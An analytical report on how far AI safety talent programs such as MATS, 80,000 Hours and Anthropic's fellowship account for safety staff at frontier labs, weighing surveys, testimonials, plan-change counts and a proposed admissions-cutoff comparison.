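If, for example, 20% of a team had done MATS and 15% had done ARENA, then between 20% and 35% had done at least one of them, depending on how many had done both. People often do ARENA before MATS, so the true share would probably be in the lower part of that range. Including BlueDot or 80,000 Hours would make the range too wide to be useful, because either might have reached anywhere from a small minority to most of a lab's safety staff.

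Anthropic's own fellowship complicates the count further because it is a talent program run by the employer. Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full time to work on safety. Turner reports that several of his MATS fellows later joined the Anthropic fellowship, so someone could go from MATS to the fellowship to a job at Anthropic, and both programs could count that person as a success. If a large share of staff came through the Anthropic fellowship, that would be evidence of how Anthropic recruits, but much weaker evidence of what EA donors have achieved.

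### How quickly the share changes

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a podcast interview around the start of 2026 (The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. He added that he believed one person on the team had 18 direct reports.

When a team triples in a year and nobody leaves, two thirds of its members at the end are new. If s is the old passage share and h is the share among the new recruits, the new share is

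(s + 2h) ÷ 3.

If s = 34%, as in the middle column for Anthropic, the share falls to 21% within a year when h = 15% and rises to 45% when h = 50%. After a second year of tripling, the original team makes up a ninth of the total, so where its members came from has little effect on the share.

MATS would struggle to supply half of the recruits at that rate. Its total rose by 185 between about January and September 2026, from 446 to 631. If Anthropic's entire safety staff of 119 tripled, and not just the alignment science team, the company would need 238 new people. Even if half of the 185 went to Anthropic, they would fill fewer than 40% of those places, and every other employer in the field would be competing for the other half.

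Transfers within the company can lower the share even faster. Suppose the transfers under way at Anthropic by December 2026 came to 150 people, none of whom had been through MATS. Adding them to the 119 would cut the middle estimate from 34% to 15%, even if no alumni left. Any figure for a lab's passage share therefore needs a date as well as a definition of the team.

### How to get a better count

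The labs could answer the question from their employees' CVs, but they would not give Olson even a headcount, so a breakdown by fellowship seems unlikely. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had since filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. An S-1 normally gives the number of employees, but American securities rules do not require a company to say where its employees trained.

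An outsider could do a decent count by hand. They would choose a team and a date, list the team's members from team pages and the names on its recent papers, and check each name against CVs, LinkedIn profiles and the programs' alumni pages, recording each type of contact separately. Anthropic's 119 people would take one researcher a week or two. For a larger team, a random sample would be enough, though less precise. If 25 people in a sample of 100 were MATS alumni, the share in the whole team would probably be between about 17% and 34%. That range is about as wide as the one in the table for the three labs, but it would be based on observed careers.

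No one seems to have counted how many safety staff at the three labs came through these programs yet. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares how much safety research the labs publish rather than their staff's backgrounds, though the same publications could be a starting point for author lists. AI Watch, Issa Rice's public database of people and their employers, was last updated in June 2024. It lists 363 people at OpenAI, including the executive Brad Lightcap, and the great majority of its 9,061 positions have no category. Its entry for Neel Nanda lists Anthropic and a Berkeley research centre, but not Google DeepMind, where he now works.

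Author lists are also an unreliable way to count program alumni. MATS's site features a well-known 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. It has 19 authors, many of them from Anthropic, and MATS credits one of them, Meg Tong, as its fellow. A count based on that paper would put MATS's share at about 5%. But the paper is on the site because a fellow worked on it, and some of the other authors may have come through different programs. Papers also list outside collaborators and temporary fellows alongside permanent staff, while security and monitoring engineers may publish nothing. A fair sample would draw on every paper from the team over a fixed period, exclude the outsiders, and use other sources to add team members who don't publish.

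Even then, the count would work much better for MATS than for 80,000 Hours, because people put a three-month fellowship on their CV, but hardly anyone lists a podcast or an hour's conversation with a careers adviser. Finding out about those would require asking the staff themselves.

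## What do people in the field say brought them there?

Coefficient Giving asked people who work on catastrophic risks what brought them to the field, first in 2020 and again in 2023. In the second survey, 60% of respondents listed a program that Coefficient Giving had funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. Some respondents worked at AI labs, but the funder has not published their answers separately, so the published results don't give a figure for safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two lab researchers, Neel Nanda and Gabriel Wu, have given longer accounts that show more clearly what each program did for them.

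### The 2023 survey

Bergal gives the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents either worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included lab employees, staff at technical, policy and talent organisations, and early-career people the funder thought promising. Bergal doesn't say how many were in each group.

One question asked respondents for the four most important influences on their current career. They had no list to choose from, and some named a partner or their own curiosity. Bergal's team sorted the answers by hand into categories that she calls somewhat subjective. The table shows some of the most common answers, along with the bootcamps and MATS.

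| Influence | Respondents naming it in their top four | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
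| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

People in the field credit Yudkowsky, an early and insistent writer on the dangers of AI, about as much as all the conferences combined. If every talent program had closed in 2019, people could still have read his essays, and some of those who credit a student group might have entered the field because of his writing instead.

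MATS's 2% looks low given the estimate that about a fifth of the labs' safety staff are MATS alumni. Timing partly explains the difference. Bergal says the survey mainly picked up influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS only began in late 2021, so few people had time to complete the program, find a job and come to the funder's attention by 2023. The sample also included people in policy and event organising, who had less reason to do a technical fellowship.

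The question may also have understated the influence of MATS. Ryan Kidd, who now helps run the program, gave Bergal a ranked list of seven influences on his own career. His university's EA group came first and Ord's book *The Precipice* second. The MATS research phase came last, although he says it started his career. If Kidd had named only his top four, MATS would not have appeared. If other people answer as he does, the survey gives more weight to what first interested them in the subject than to what later got them a job.

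One also can't work out from the overall result what share of lab employees named a funded program. If 33 of the 329 respondents worked at labs, all or none of them could be among the about 197 respondents who named one.

Bergal acknowledges the survey's biases. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run talent programs, and people suggested by a program are more likely than others to credit a program. If, for example, 100 respondents came from such organisations and 90 of them named a funded program, about 47% of the other 229 would have named one. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. Bergal's team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she doesn't publish corrected figures.

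People who quote the result often leave out these warnings. 80,000 Hours writes in its career guide that over 60% of several hundred people "in the field" cited a specific project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The guide is about AI safety, but the survey covered catastrophic risks in general and included people who had not yet taken a job in any of these areas. The guide's main text doesn't mention how the funder found the respondents.

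### What the 2020 survey adds

The earlier survey was smaller, but the funder published much more about it. It ran from September to November 2020. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts about the results, that most of the influences it recorded probably date from 2015 to 2018. The survey predates MATS and BlueDot, so it doesn't measure the influence of either.

To choose whom to survey, Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. As a guide, the adviser had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being barred from the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, each spending about three hours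 on the survey in return for a $200 payment or donation. The high response rate limits bias from people who didn't reply. The bigger risk of bias comes from how people were selected, because anyone unknown to all the advisers could not be invited.

Respondents first listed the influences since they became teenagers that had made them likely to do more good than siblings or classmates of similar ability, then picked the four most important. This differs slightly from asking what led them to their careers, because a researcher might credit a workshop with making them better at a job they would have taken anyway.

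The 217 people named 867 top factors. Open Philanthropy judged that 45% to 50% of these were clearly connected with EA or neighbouring ideas. The rest included a supportive family and a naturally open mind. This figure can't be compared with the 60% from 2023, because the 2020 figure is a share of answers and the 2023 figure is a share of people. If every respondent had named one program and three other things, the 2020 method would give 25% and the 2023 method 100%.

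Respondents named EA groups, mostly at universities, among these top factors far more often than 80,000 Hours or any other organisation, author or meeting place that Open Philanthropy tracked. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit given to all groups. These four were older than most, and their members already had unusually good prospects. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group that they said had influenced them. Some said that running it had drawn them further in, which is plausible, but a student who sets up a group must already have been interested.

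Open Philanthropy's survey also reached some lab staff. OpenAI scored well when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to people whose careers it thought more valuable. It explains that OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. They were crediting the job itself, which doesn't show whether a talent program helped them get it. The survey took place shortly before several of OpenAI's staff left and formed Anthropic.

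Respondents' answers depended partly on how the question was asked. After the open question, they rated the effect of each of 34 listed organisations, authors and meeting places. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on measures based on these ratings, but 13th or 15th on measures based on what people had written unprompted. It advises readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, partly because respondents may have been crediting it for other organisations that it funded.

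Some respondents gave inconsistent answers within the same questionnaire. Open Philanthropy checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about 20% had named an organisation, author or meeting place from the list among their top factors in the open question, but later left it out of their top three from the list and chose something that had not been a top factor. The rankings can therefore show that a program was among the major influences, but they are weak evidence that it mattered more than the one ranked just below it.

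### Neel Nanda

Nanda found effective altruism through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky that he read at 14. He later attended ESPR, a summer camp, and made friends in the EA group at Cambridge. His call with 80,000 Hours came in his second year. When he finished his degree in 2020, he nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided to spend a year on AI safety internships instead. He did three, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and a Berkeley research centre. Anthropic then offered him a job, and Chris Olah, his mentor there, introduced him to interpretability research. He told Bergal that from then on it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in the field.

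He passed through several programs, and he makes a good case that they changed his career, because the alternative was a job offer he nearly accepted. The call probably contributed to his turning it down. It left him more willing to act without being certain, and he gives much the same reason for his decision, more than a year later, to choose the internships over Jane Street. But that later decision may have shaped how he describes the call.

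80,000 Hours gives a similar account of the call, and adds that it helped Nanda find the internship in Oxford. The internship seems to be the step he could most easily have skipped. He says the theoretical work he did there had little impact, whereas at DeepMind he got a much clearer sense that safety research was a career he could learn. He could also have done without some of the introductions, since he already knew some of the people. A friend in the Cambridge group could have advised him to contact them, though he says nobody else had got him to do it.

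The camp and the student group overlap even more. Both gave him friends in a movement he had already discovered online, so he might well have become a safety researcher even if he had missed one of them. If he had missed both, and the call as well, he seems much more likely to have gone into finance. As with the invented Tomas, asking about each program separately could make them all look unimportant, even if together they decided his career.

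The pandemic, rather than any program, put Nanda off the master's degree he had planned, because he would have had to do it under COVID restrictions. In a normal year he might have taken the degree and reached AI safety later, or gone into finance afterwards. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda attributed his success mostly to luck.

He doesn't tell Bergal whom Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have hired in his place, and he had no particular reason to know. Olah was already at Anthropic to teach him, so his story doesn't suggest that the company's interpretability work depended on him. He may still have brought other people into the labs. In the podcast, 80,000 Hours credits him with mentoring about 50 people, of whom about seven now work at frontier AI companies. If the call did change his career, it may also have contributed to theirs, as may the programs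 they attended themselves.

### Gabriel Wu

Wu says someone gave him *The Precipice*, Ord's book about existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined the student group, did REMIX, a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, and then interned at Redwood. He later worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and applied to labs. Several people persuaded him to join OpenAI. His account includes no equivalent of the Jane Street offer.

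Wu is most definite about the older students in the group, whose encouragement he says made him much more likely to do REMIX. He doesn't say that he would otherwise have left the field, or what else he might have done. He was already spending his evenings on existential risk, so he would probably have come across AI safety anyway, but it's less obvious that he would have had a bootcamp, an internship and the contacts that came with them by the time he applied for jobs. The club and the bootcamp may therefore have affected how soon a lab would hire him more than whether he wanted to work at one.

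REMIX may have been harder to replace than any single person at Harvard. It introduced him to Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, and he names the chance to visit the centre as another important influence. But another research program in Berkeley might have led to the same contacts. Several people then encouraged him to choose OpenAI, so no single one of them seems essential. If none of them had, he might have taken a safety job elsewhere and still worked in the field.

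Claude wrote the summary of Wu's story and Bergal lightly edited it, so the exact order of events may not be reliable. Only Wu's remarks about the most important influences are in his own words.

Two other people in Bergal's collection also credit the AI safety community at Harvard. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, thinks he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a career in the field if he hadn't been around students who were planning one. He also says that a conversation in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, probably got him his present job. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had worried about AI since high school but didn't know that anyone was working on it until he met people at Harvard who were. The Harvard group may have been exceptionally good at drawing people into the field, or Bergal, who chose the testimonials, may just know a lot of its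 former members. The 2020 survey is some evidence for the first explanation, since Harvard's groups were among the most influential in it.

### People who would have come anyway

Some people value a program without thinking that it redirected them. Catherine Brewer, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, guesses that being around people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner, though she adds that this led to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

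In a survey, someone who entered the field six months sooner because of a program could truthfully name it among their top four influences, and so could someone who gave up finance because of it. If a research career lasts ten years, six months is 5% of one. If 60 out of 100 people name a program and each entered the field six months sooner because of it, the programs have added the equivalent of three careers, before subtracting the work of people who would otherwise have filled those jobs. If all 60 would otherwise have worked in finance, the programs have added 60 careers, before the same subtraction. The published results don't show where respondents fall between those extremes.

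### People who came by another route

Bergal chose her testimonials from people whose work she thinks has a high impact, and says she cherry-picked them to some extent. Nanda and Wu are the only two who work at one of the three labs, and neither is at Anthropic now. Her collection includes no machine-learning researcher who finished a doctorate, read a lab's papers and applied without help from any program. It also includes nobody whom a lab moved from training models to a safety team, although Anthropic has recently moved dozens of people this way. A funder that wants to show what its grants achieve has little reason to look for either kind of person.

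Nonlinear published a set of interviews about how researchers got into AI safety. It warned that the researchers were not a random sample and that survivorship bias might affect their answers. People who took the same steps and failed to get a job would not have been interviewed.

People can pursue a doctorate and also get help from a program. Open Philanthropy reported that 39% of respondents to the 2020 survey had a doctorate or were working towards one. Marius Hobbhahn was partway through a PhD in machine learning when he did MATS, and Kidd helped run an EA group during his PhD in physics. If a lab said that half its safety team had come from doctoral programs, we would still know little about how many had also been fellows or had advising calls.

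Internal transfers are a clearer alternative, since the company's decision may fully explain them. But an engineer who moved from pretraining to safety might have asked for the transfer after years of listening to the 80,000 Hours podcast, and her employment record would look the same either way.

The best existing source on other routes may be the answers from the 40% of respondents in 2023, about 130 people, who didn't name a program that Bergal's team funded. Some probably used one but ranked other things higher, and others may have come through university research or an ordinary job application. Bergal says she can't share the individual written answers, so outsiders can't tell how many of these respondents worked at a lab or how they got there.

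### "I would not be here without it"

Someone who says this is guessing how their life would otherwise have gone, and even a sensible guess can credit the wrong thing. Kaufman may be right that he owes his job to the conversation in the hot tub, but it took place at a retreat organised to bring students and researchers together, and the two might otherwise have talked over dinner. An event can feel decisive even when its setting made something similar likely, and in that case the setting, here the retreat, deserves more of the credit.

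Open Philanthropy says people may overestimate how much particular events shaped their lives, especially events whose effects are not obvious. It also suspects that some respondents, when asked whether an organisation helped them, unconsciously answer the easier question of whether they like it. Both errors would make programs look more important than they were, because graduates tend to like the program that trained them, and a retreat or fellowship makes a better story than a gradual change of mind.

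Faulty memory can also lead people to give a program too little credit. The typical respondent in 2020 had first heard of EA or related ideas at 20, but on average respondents thought 16 would have been the best age. Open Philanthropy notes that they may have wanted to seem as if they had always been sympathetic, or may have remembered their younger selves as closer to their present views than they were. A researcher who now worries about AI every day may sincerely recall having always been headed for the field, and forget how vague the idea seemed before a summer school made it concrete. Because memory can err in either direction, there is no standard discount to apply to what people say about their own careers.

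The 2020 survey is also mostly a collection of success stories, as Rose points out, with little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or who might have taken it up under other conditions. This would be a problem even if everyone's memory were perfect. Suppose that a student group has 100 members and five become safety researchers, all of whom thank the group. If four out of 100 equally interested students at a university with no such group do the same, the group has added one researcher. If none do, it has added five, but the five testimonials would be much the same in both cases.

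Some accounts are still stronger evidence than others. Nanda can point to a job that he nearly took, and a sceptic could in principle check the offer and its date. Brewer roughly estimates how much time she gained. "It was very counterfactual for me" is weaker evidence, however sincere, when the speaker doesn't describe what they would have done otherwise. The answers would be stronger if people wrote down their plans before a program began, and stronger still if someone also followed applicants who narrowly missed a place. That would require the programs' help, because only they have the names of the people they turned away.

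## What have 80,000 Hours and MATS found about their own effects?

80,000 Hours has counts going back to 2011 of the careers it thinks it changed, and it has corrected its methods more than once. In 2019 an analyst at its funder estimated that it had overstated its effect on the careers it was tracking by about a factor of two. MATS has surveyed its alumni, who most often say it improved their skills, strengthened their résumés and gave them useful contacts, but those answers don't show how many researchers it added to the field. Comparing alumni with narrowly rejected applicants would give better evidence of that.

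### What counts as a plan change

In most of its evaluations, 80,000 Hours counts "plan changes". At first, staff counted a person whose plans had shifted by 20% if 80,000 Hours could plausibly take credit. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports 107 cases by December 2013. Staff found more than 60 through the organisation's own impact survey and the rest through coaching, earlier evaluations and people they already knew about.

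The 20% referred to confidence. A student whose estimate of her chance of going into research rose from 30% to 50% would have qualified. Few people know their own plans that precisely, which is partly why 80,000 Hours had replaced the rule by 2015. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* counted people who said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. They also had to name the old path, the new path and the kind of contact responsible. Switching from maths to economics within academia counted, and so did keeping the same career but giving away an extra 10% of one's income. An internship in a new field followed by a return to the original plan did not. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* puts the total at 453 by the end of 2015.

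Many of those 453 may have had nothing to do with AI. The rule was based on what people intended to do rather than the jobs they got, and it relied on their own accounts of what had caused the change. 80,000 Hours knew this, and left harder questions, such as whether another group would have had the same effect, to a separate evaluation every year or two.

Staff also scored the changes, because they thought some were worth far more than others, and called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". Scores ran from 0.1 through 1 to 10, and staff would have traded one change rated 10 for ten rated 1. According to its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) generally gave a successful move into one of its priority careers at least 10 if it had played an important role. A score therefore combined the value of the new career with a guess at how much of the change 80,000 Hours had caused.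 An outstanding researcher whom it had influenced only slightly could get the same score as a less promising one whose change of career was entirely its doing.

In 2017 staff added scores of 100 and 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports 50 changes rated 10 that year, up from 19 the year before, and lists technical AI safety first among the destinations. It also reports ten changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000, in a total of roughly 2,400 points for the year. Eleven people therefore supplied about four fifths of the points, and one of them supplied about two fifths, so misjudging that one person would have made the year's total badly wrong.

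Some high scores may have reflected people reaching positions earlier than they otherwise would have. *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, a forum post, quotes the organisation's explanation that a score of 100 went to larger shifts into more senior positions. Donors and researchers whom 80,000 Hours consulted typically valued reaching one of these positions one to three years early at more than $1 million in donations. On that valuation, someone who would have reached the position later anyway could still earn a very high score.

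### The check in 2019

The analyst, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some said 80,000 Hours had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. In *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, 80,000 Hours calls its credulity about career changes the most important mistake it found that year. It then adopted a stricter standard, and five changes that had scored 100 or more did not meet it.

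80,000 Hours thinks it especially overestimated its effect on people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the rest of the movement was also helping them change careers. Neel Nanda, for example, already had friends in the Cambridge group when he had his call. The organisation also found that it had overvalued getting people into jobs sooner, because it ignored what they would have learned in the meantime. A software engineer who waited two more years to join a safety team would have arrived as a better engineer, so joining two years early is worth less than two years' work.

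Cotra's factor of two may not apply to MATS, or even to 80,000 Hours' later figures. She followed up some of the top cases, under a scoring system that staff have since dropped, and she still relied on people's memories. Her employer had also funded 80,000 Hours, though a funder deciding how much to give has good reason to want an accurate answer. Asking more detailed questions about what people would otherwise have done was enough to halve the estimate, so the drop doesn't imply that anyone lied.

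80,000 Hours spent about one person's working year on two replacement measures. For "top plan changes", staff investigate each case in depth, asking what else influenced the person and what they would probably have done otherwise. "Criteria-based plan changes" are quicker to rate and cover more people. They count anyone who took a different job or graduate course, if there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

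*80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 criteria-based plan changes for 2020. It also reported a net 11 top plan changes, because staff had added 12 and removed one after reassessing it. Benjamin Todd, who ran the organisation at the time, was disappointed that 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer plan changes than 2017 on a bigger budget. According to a reader's summary under *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, one of the organisation's guesses was that advisers in 2017 had encouraged AI safety work more forcefully, which may have changed more plans but probably also pushed some people too hard.

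People who change their career plans don't always get the jobs they planned for. In early 2018, key people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that a would-be researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programs in machine learning. 80,000 Hours chose the top ten as the standard for its own advice, but some people it had advised in 2017 were already following an older recommendation. 80,000 Hours thought their studies left them with good alternatives. Still, some of them may have changed their plans for the sake of AI safety and never become safety researchers.

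### The 2022 user survey

In 2022, 1,021 people told 80,000 Hours in a survey that it had increased their impact. Staff classed 266 of them as criteria-based plan changes, across all the causes the organisation covers. That label requires only a 30% chance that a person's career changed, so the 266 could represent as few as 80 changed careers if each person only just qualified. After reading the answers, staff rated 19 as the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 as moderately impressive.

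The people who answered the survey were already users of 80,000 Hours. The organization advertised it in its newsletter, on its podcast and website, and in online groups for effective altruists. It also emailed everyone it had advised, people whom staff had noted as successes, and people whose plan changes it had already rated between 1 and 10. Team leads wrote personally to people their own work had affected. This was a sensible way to find as many success stories as possible, but it can't show how common they are among all users, let alone among the staff of a lab's safety team.

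In the same survey, 61% said 80,000 Hours had influenced their career more than any other EA resource, compared with 7% for the Centre for Effective Altruism. People who answer an appeal in the 80,000 Hours newsletter are unlikely to name another organisation as their main influence. Even so, 59% said the Centre had influenced them too, and 61% had heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours.

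The number of plan changes that staff find also depends on who sees the survey. After 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage in 2019, new subscriptions fell by about 40% for roughly eight months. The organisation worried that this had damaged its evaluation, because people whose plans have changed are much more likely to fill in the survey if they subscribe. With fewer subscribers, staff would find fewer plan changes even if the organisation had caused just as many.

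### Counting placements

80,000 Hours' more recent figures are mostly about jobs. Its *Organisational reviews* lists short half-yearly updates in place of in-depth reviews, and the latest covers the second half of 2025. In the last longer review, which covers 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) warns that keeping the review brief made it more positive than it would otherwise have been.

80,000 Hours runs a headhunting service that sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates. It reports 491 searches since 2023 and knows of 24 placements in which a search made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. It says that in 15 cases from 2025 the role "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". Its evidence is that the employer wasn't already considering the person and the person hadn't applied. This is good evidence that the employer would not otherwise have hired that person,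 but someone else might have filled the role. In a 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours says that roughly half of the people eventually hired for roles it searches for were never in its database, so employers often find somebody by other means.

The figures for the job board are larger. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through it in 2024, and thought the true total could be up to three times as high. For its *Half-year update*, the organisation surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. Some of these applicants would have seen the vacancy elsewhere, so without the board the employers would have lost less than that share of their top candidates.

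80,000 Hours breaks down its job-board placements by employer, which could be a starting point for a count at the three labs. But a placement only means that someone found the opportunity on the board. Lena, the invented doctoral student with a list of labs, could have found a job there that she would have applied for anyway. Placements also include volunteer projects, grants and fellowships, including MATS, so someone who found MATS on the board can count as a success for both organisations.

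The broadest current claim is in 80,000 Hours' *About*, which says the organisation has supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers to work on AI risk. It doesn't define "supported", which could mean anything from an introduction that led to a job to a few useful articles. The figure can't be compared with the 11 top plan changes of 2020.

80,000 Hours publishes some findings against its own interest. It spent $4.8 million on advertising over two and a half years, then concluded in 2025 that the ads were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, and cut them back. It also guessed that it was still seeing diminishing returns per staff member as it grew, in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*.

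### MATS's alumni survey

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the program had helped them. It received 123 responses and analysed 106, leaving out the earliest cohorts. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13). If all 106 respondents saw the question, fewer than a third gave the most common answer.

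The analysis is unsigned, and its written conclusions don't match its numbers. According to the text, connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and fewer people named skills, but skills were named most often. The claim is easier to defend if résumé, connections and references are combined, for a total of 75 mentions, though the same person may have named all three. The text also puts the share of alumni at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+" across cohorts, while the table shows 83% to 100%.

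The table's "frontier lab" column is harder to explain. Its figures range from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort, which adds up to 86 of the 106 people. The column for AI safety organisations adds up to 101, so at least 81 people must be in both. Some overlap makes sense, because a job on Anthropic's alignment team could fit either description. But 86 is about the same as the middle estimate given earlier for all MATS alumni at the three labs. It also includes 31 people from the summer 2025 cohort and its extension, most of whom can hardly have found a lasting job by the time of the survey.

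The column also gives 100% for four people from the extension that ended in July 2024. About five months after it ended, MATS followed up with 18 people from that extension and found no clear case of anyone joining a frontier lab as planned. Labs may have hired some of them since, but the column probably counts something broader than employment at a lab.

Other figures in the table could be too high, because alumni who are doing well are more likely to reply, or too low, because MATS treated blank answers as "no".

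Even accurate answers would not show whether MATS had made any team larger. Suppose a lab has the budget for ten safety researchers and has twelve qualified applicants. A MATS fellowship, or a reference from a mentor the hiring manager trusts, may move one applicant from eleventh place to ninth. That person can truthfully say that MATS got them the job, but they have displaced another applicant, and the lab still has ten researchers.

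A reference can do more when the lab has money but few candidates it trusts. If a manager would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire, a colleague who has watched the candidate work for three months may persuade her to fill it. Better skills can also enlarge the team if they help someone meet a standard that few applicants reach. Alumni usually can't tell whether their own hiring made the team larger, because only the employer sees the other applicants.

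### Kidd's comparison

Ryan Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, says that MATS puts more emphasis on speeding up researchers' development than on drawing people from other careers, because researchers take a long time to train and mentors are scarce. He thinks MATS should be compared with a world in which "junior researchers apply for funding and move to a research hub" and hope that a mentor will answer their emails, while organisations struggle to grow even with extra money.

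On this account, MATS mostly helps people start safety research sooner and do it better. The junior researcher in Kidd's example is already trying to do safety research, so MATS might save that person a year of unanswered emails and provide better training, but it wouldn't be responsible for their whole career in the field.

Parts of the comparison are realistic. Marius Hobbhahn did his first safety research on a grant, much as Kidd describes. Some people are in roughly this position even after the fellowship. About five months after the 2024 extension, a third of the alumni who answered MATS's follow-up were doing independent research.

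Kidd's remarks about people the field turns away suggest a different alternative. He says the best option for many of them seems to be a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company, to build their skills. MATS may have made more difference than Kidd's comparison implies if a fellow would otherwise have gone to such a company, because some people who leave for industry never come back. It may have made less difference if the fellow would have done a doctorate and then joined the same lab with more training.

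The comparison also omits any supervision the mentors would do without MATS. Some would spend the time on their own research, but others would take on interns, or fellows through a scheme like Anthropic's. Donors might pay for another fellowship. A junior researcher might then find a mentor more easily than Kidd supposes. He reports that fellows with earlier research experience generally thought MATS was significantly better than their other options, but they were comparing it with what was available while MATS was already using many of the mentors.

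Kidd has an interest in the answer, which he acknowledges. He would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team to one by MATS or a grantmaker, and says he would fund a charity evaluator for AI safety if that weren't a conflict of interest. He doubts such an evaluator could easily hire people who know the field well enough.

### Applicants just above and just below the line

One way to estimate how MATS affects careers is to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. MATS turns away many people who nearly get in. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort. Comparing all the fellows with all the rejected applicants would reveal little, because the fellows were stronger to begin with. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so if their careers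 later differ, the fellowship is the most likely reason.

MATS's selection process has two cutoffs that a researcher could use to estimate the program's effects. In the empirical research track, MATS used a language model to grade applicants and combined the grades into one score, weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Roughly the top 600 went on to the last stage, where mentors ranked them.

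Scoring above the cutoff gave an applicant only a chance of a place. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes into the last stage for people who scored below it. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 791 people at that stage in the empirical track, so many seem to have used those routes.

The mentors' rankings provide a more useful cutoff. Across all tracks, mentors ranked 188 applicants, about 70 more than there were offers, and the lower-ranked ones went on a waiting list. Those 70 or so are the obvious comparison group, because each had impressed a mentor enough to be ranked and, with about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, a mentor often has room for only one or two people.

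Suppose that two years later 60% of the 120 fellows had safety jobs, compared with 40% of the 70 people on the waiting list. The estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Comparing only the 40 people closest to the admission cutoff on each side would be fairer, but the margin would then be over 20 points, so the same 20-point difference could be due to chance. Pooling four such comparisons would reduce the margin to about 11 points.

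Some rejected applicants also apply again. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS found that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. If someone on the waiting list becomes a fellow a year later, they may be counted as a success in the group that supposedly did not attend MATS, which would make the program's effect look smaller than it was. A researcher could partly solve this by measuring how long each person took to get a first safety job, which would also test Kidd's claim about acceleration.

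Other people on the waiting list would go to a different fellowship, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds when the other programs exist. A donor to MATS needs to know that, but it isn't the combined effect of all the programs. As with the invented Tomas, the measured effect could be zero even for people who needed a fellowship of some kind.

Competition for jobs can make MATS's effect look too large. Suppose a fellow and someone on the waiting list apply for the same post, and the fellow gets it because of a mentor's reference. The study would count one safety researcher among the fellows and none on the waiting list, but the lab would have hired one of the two either way. This design can give good evidence about whether MATS changes careers, but very little about whether it enlarges a safety team. The result would also apply only to applicants near the admission cutoff, and the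 strongest fellows may have needed the program least.

A lottery would remove the remaining doubt about whether the two groups were alike. MATS could accept its clear favourites as usual, then draw lots for the last 30 places among 60 applicants whom the mentors found hard to separate. On the EA Forum, Kidd has set out a case for randomised trials. He notes that the risk would fall on civilisation rather than on the participants, presumably because a cohort chosen partly by chance would do less useful safety research. That risk would be serious if chance decided the whole cohort, but small if it only settled near-ties.

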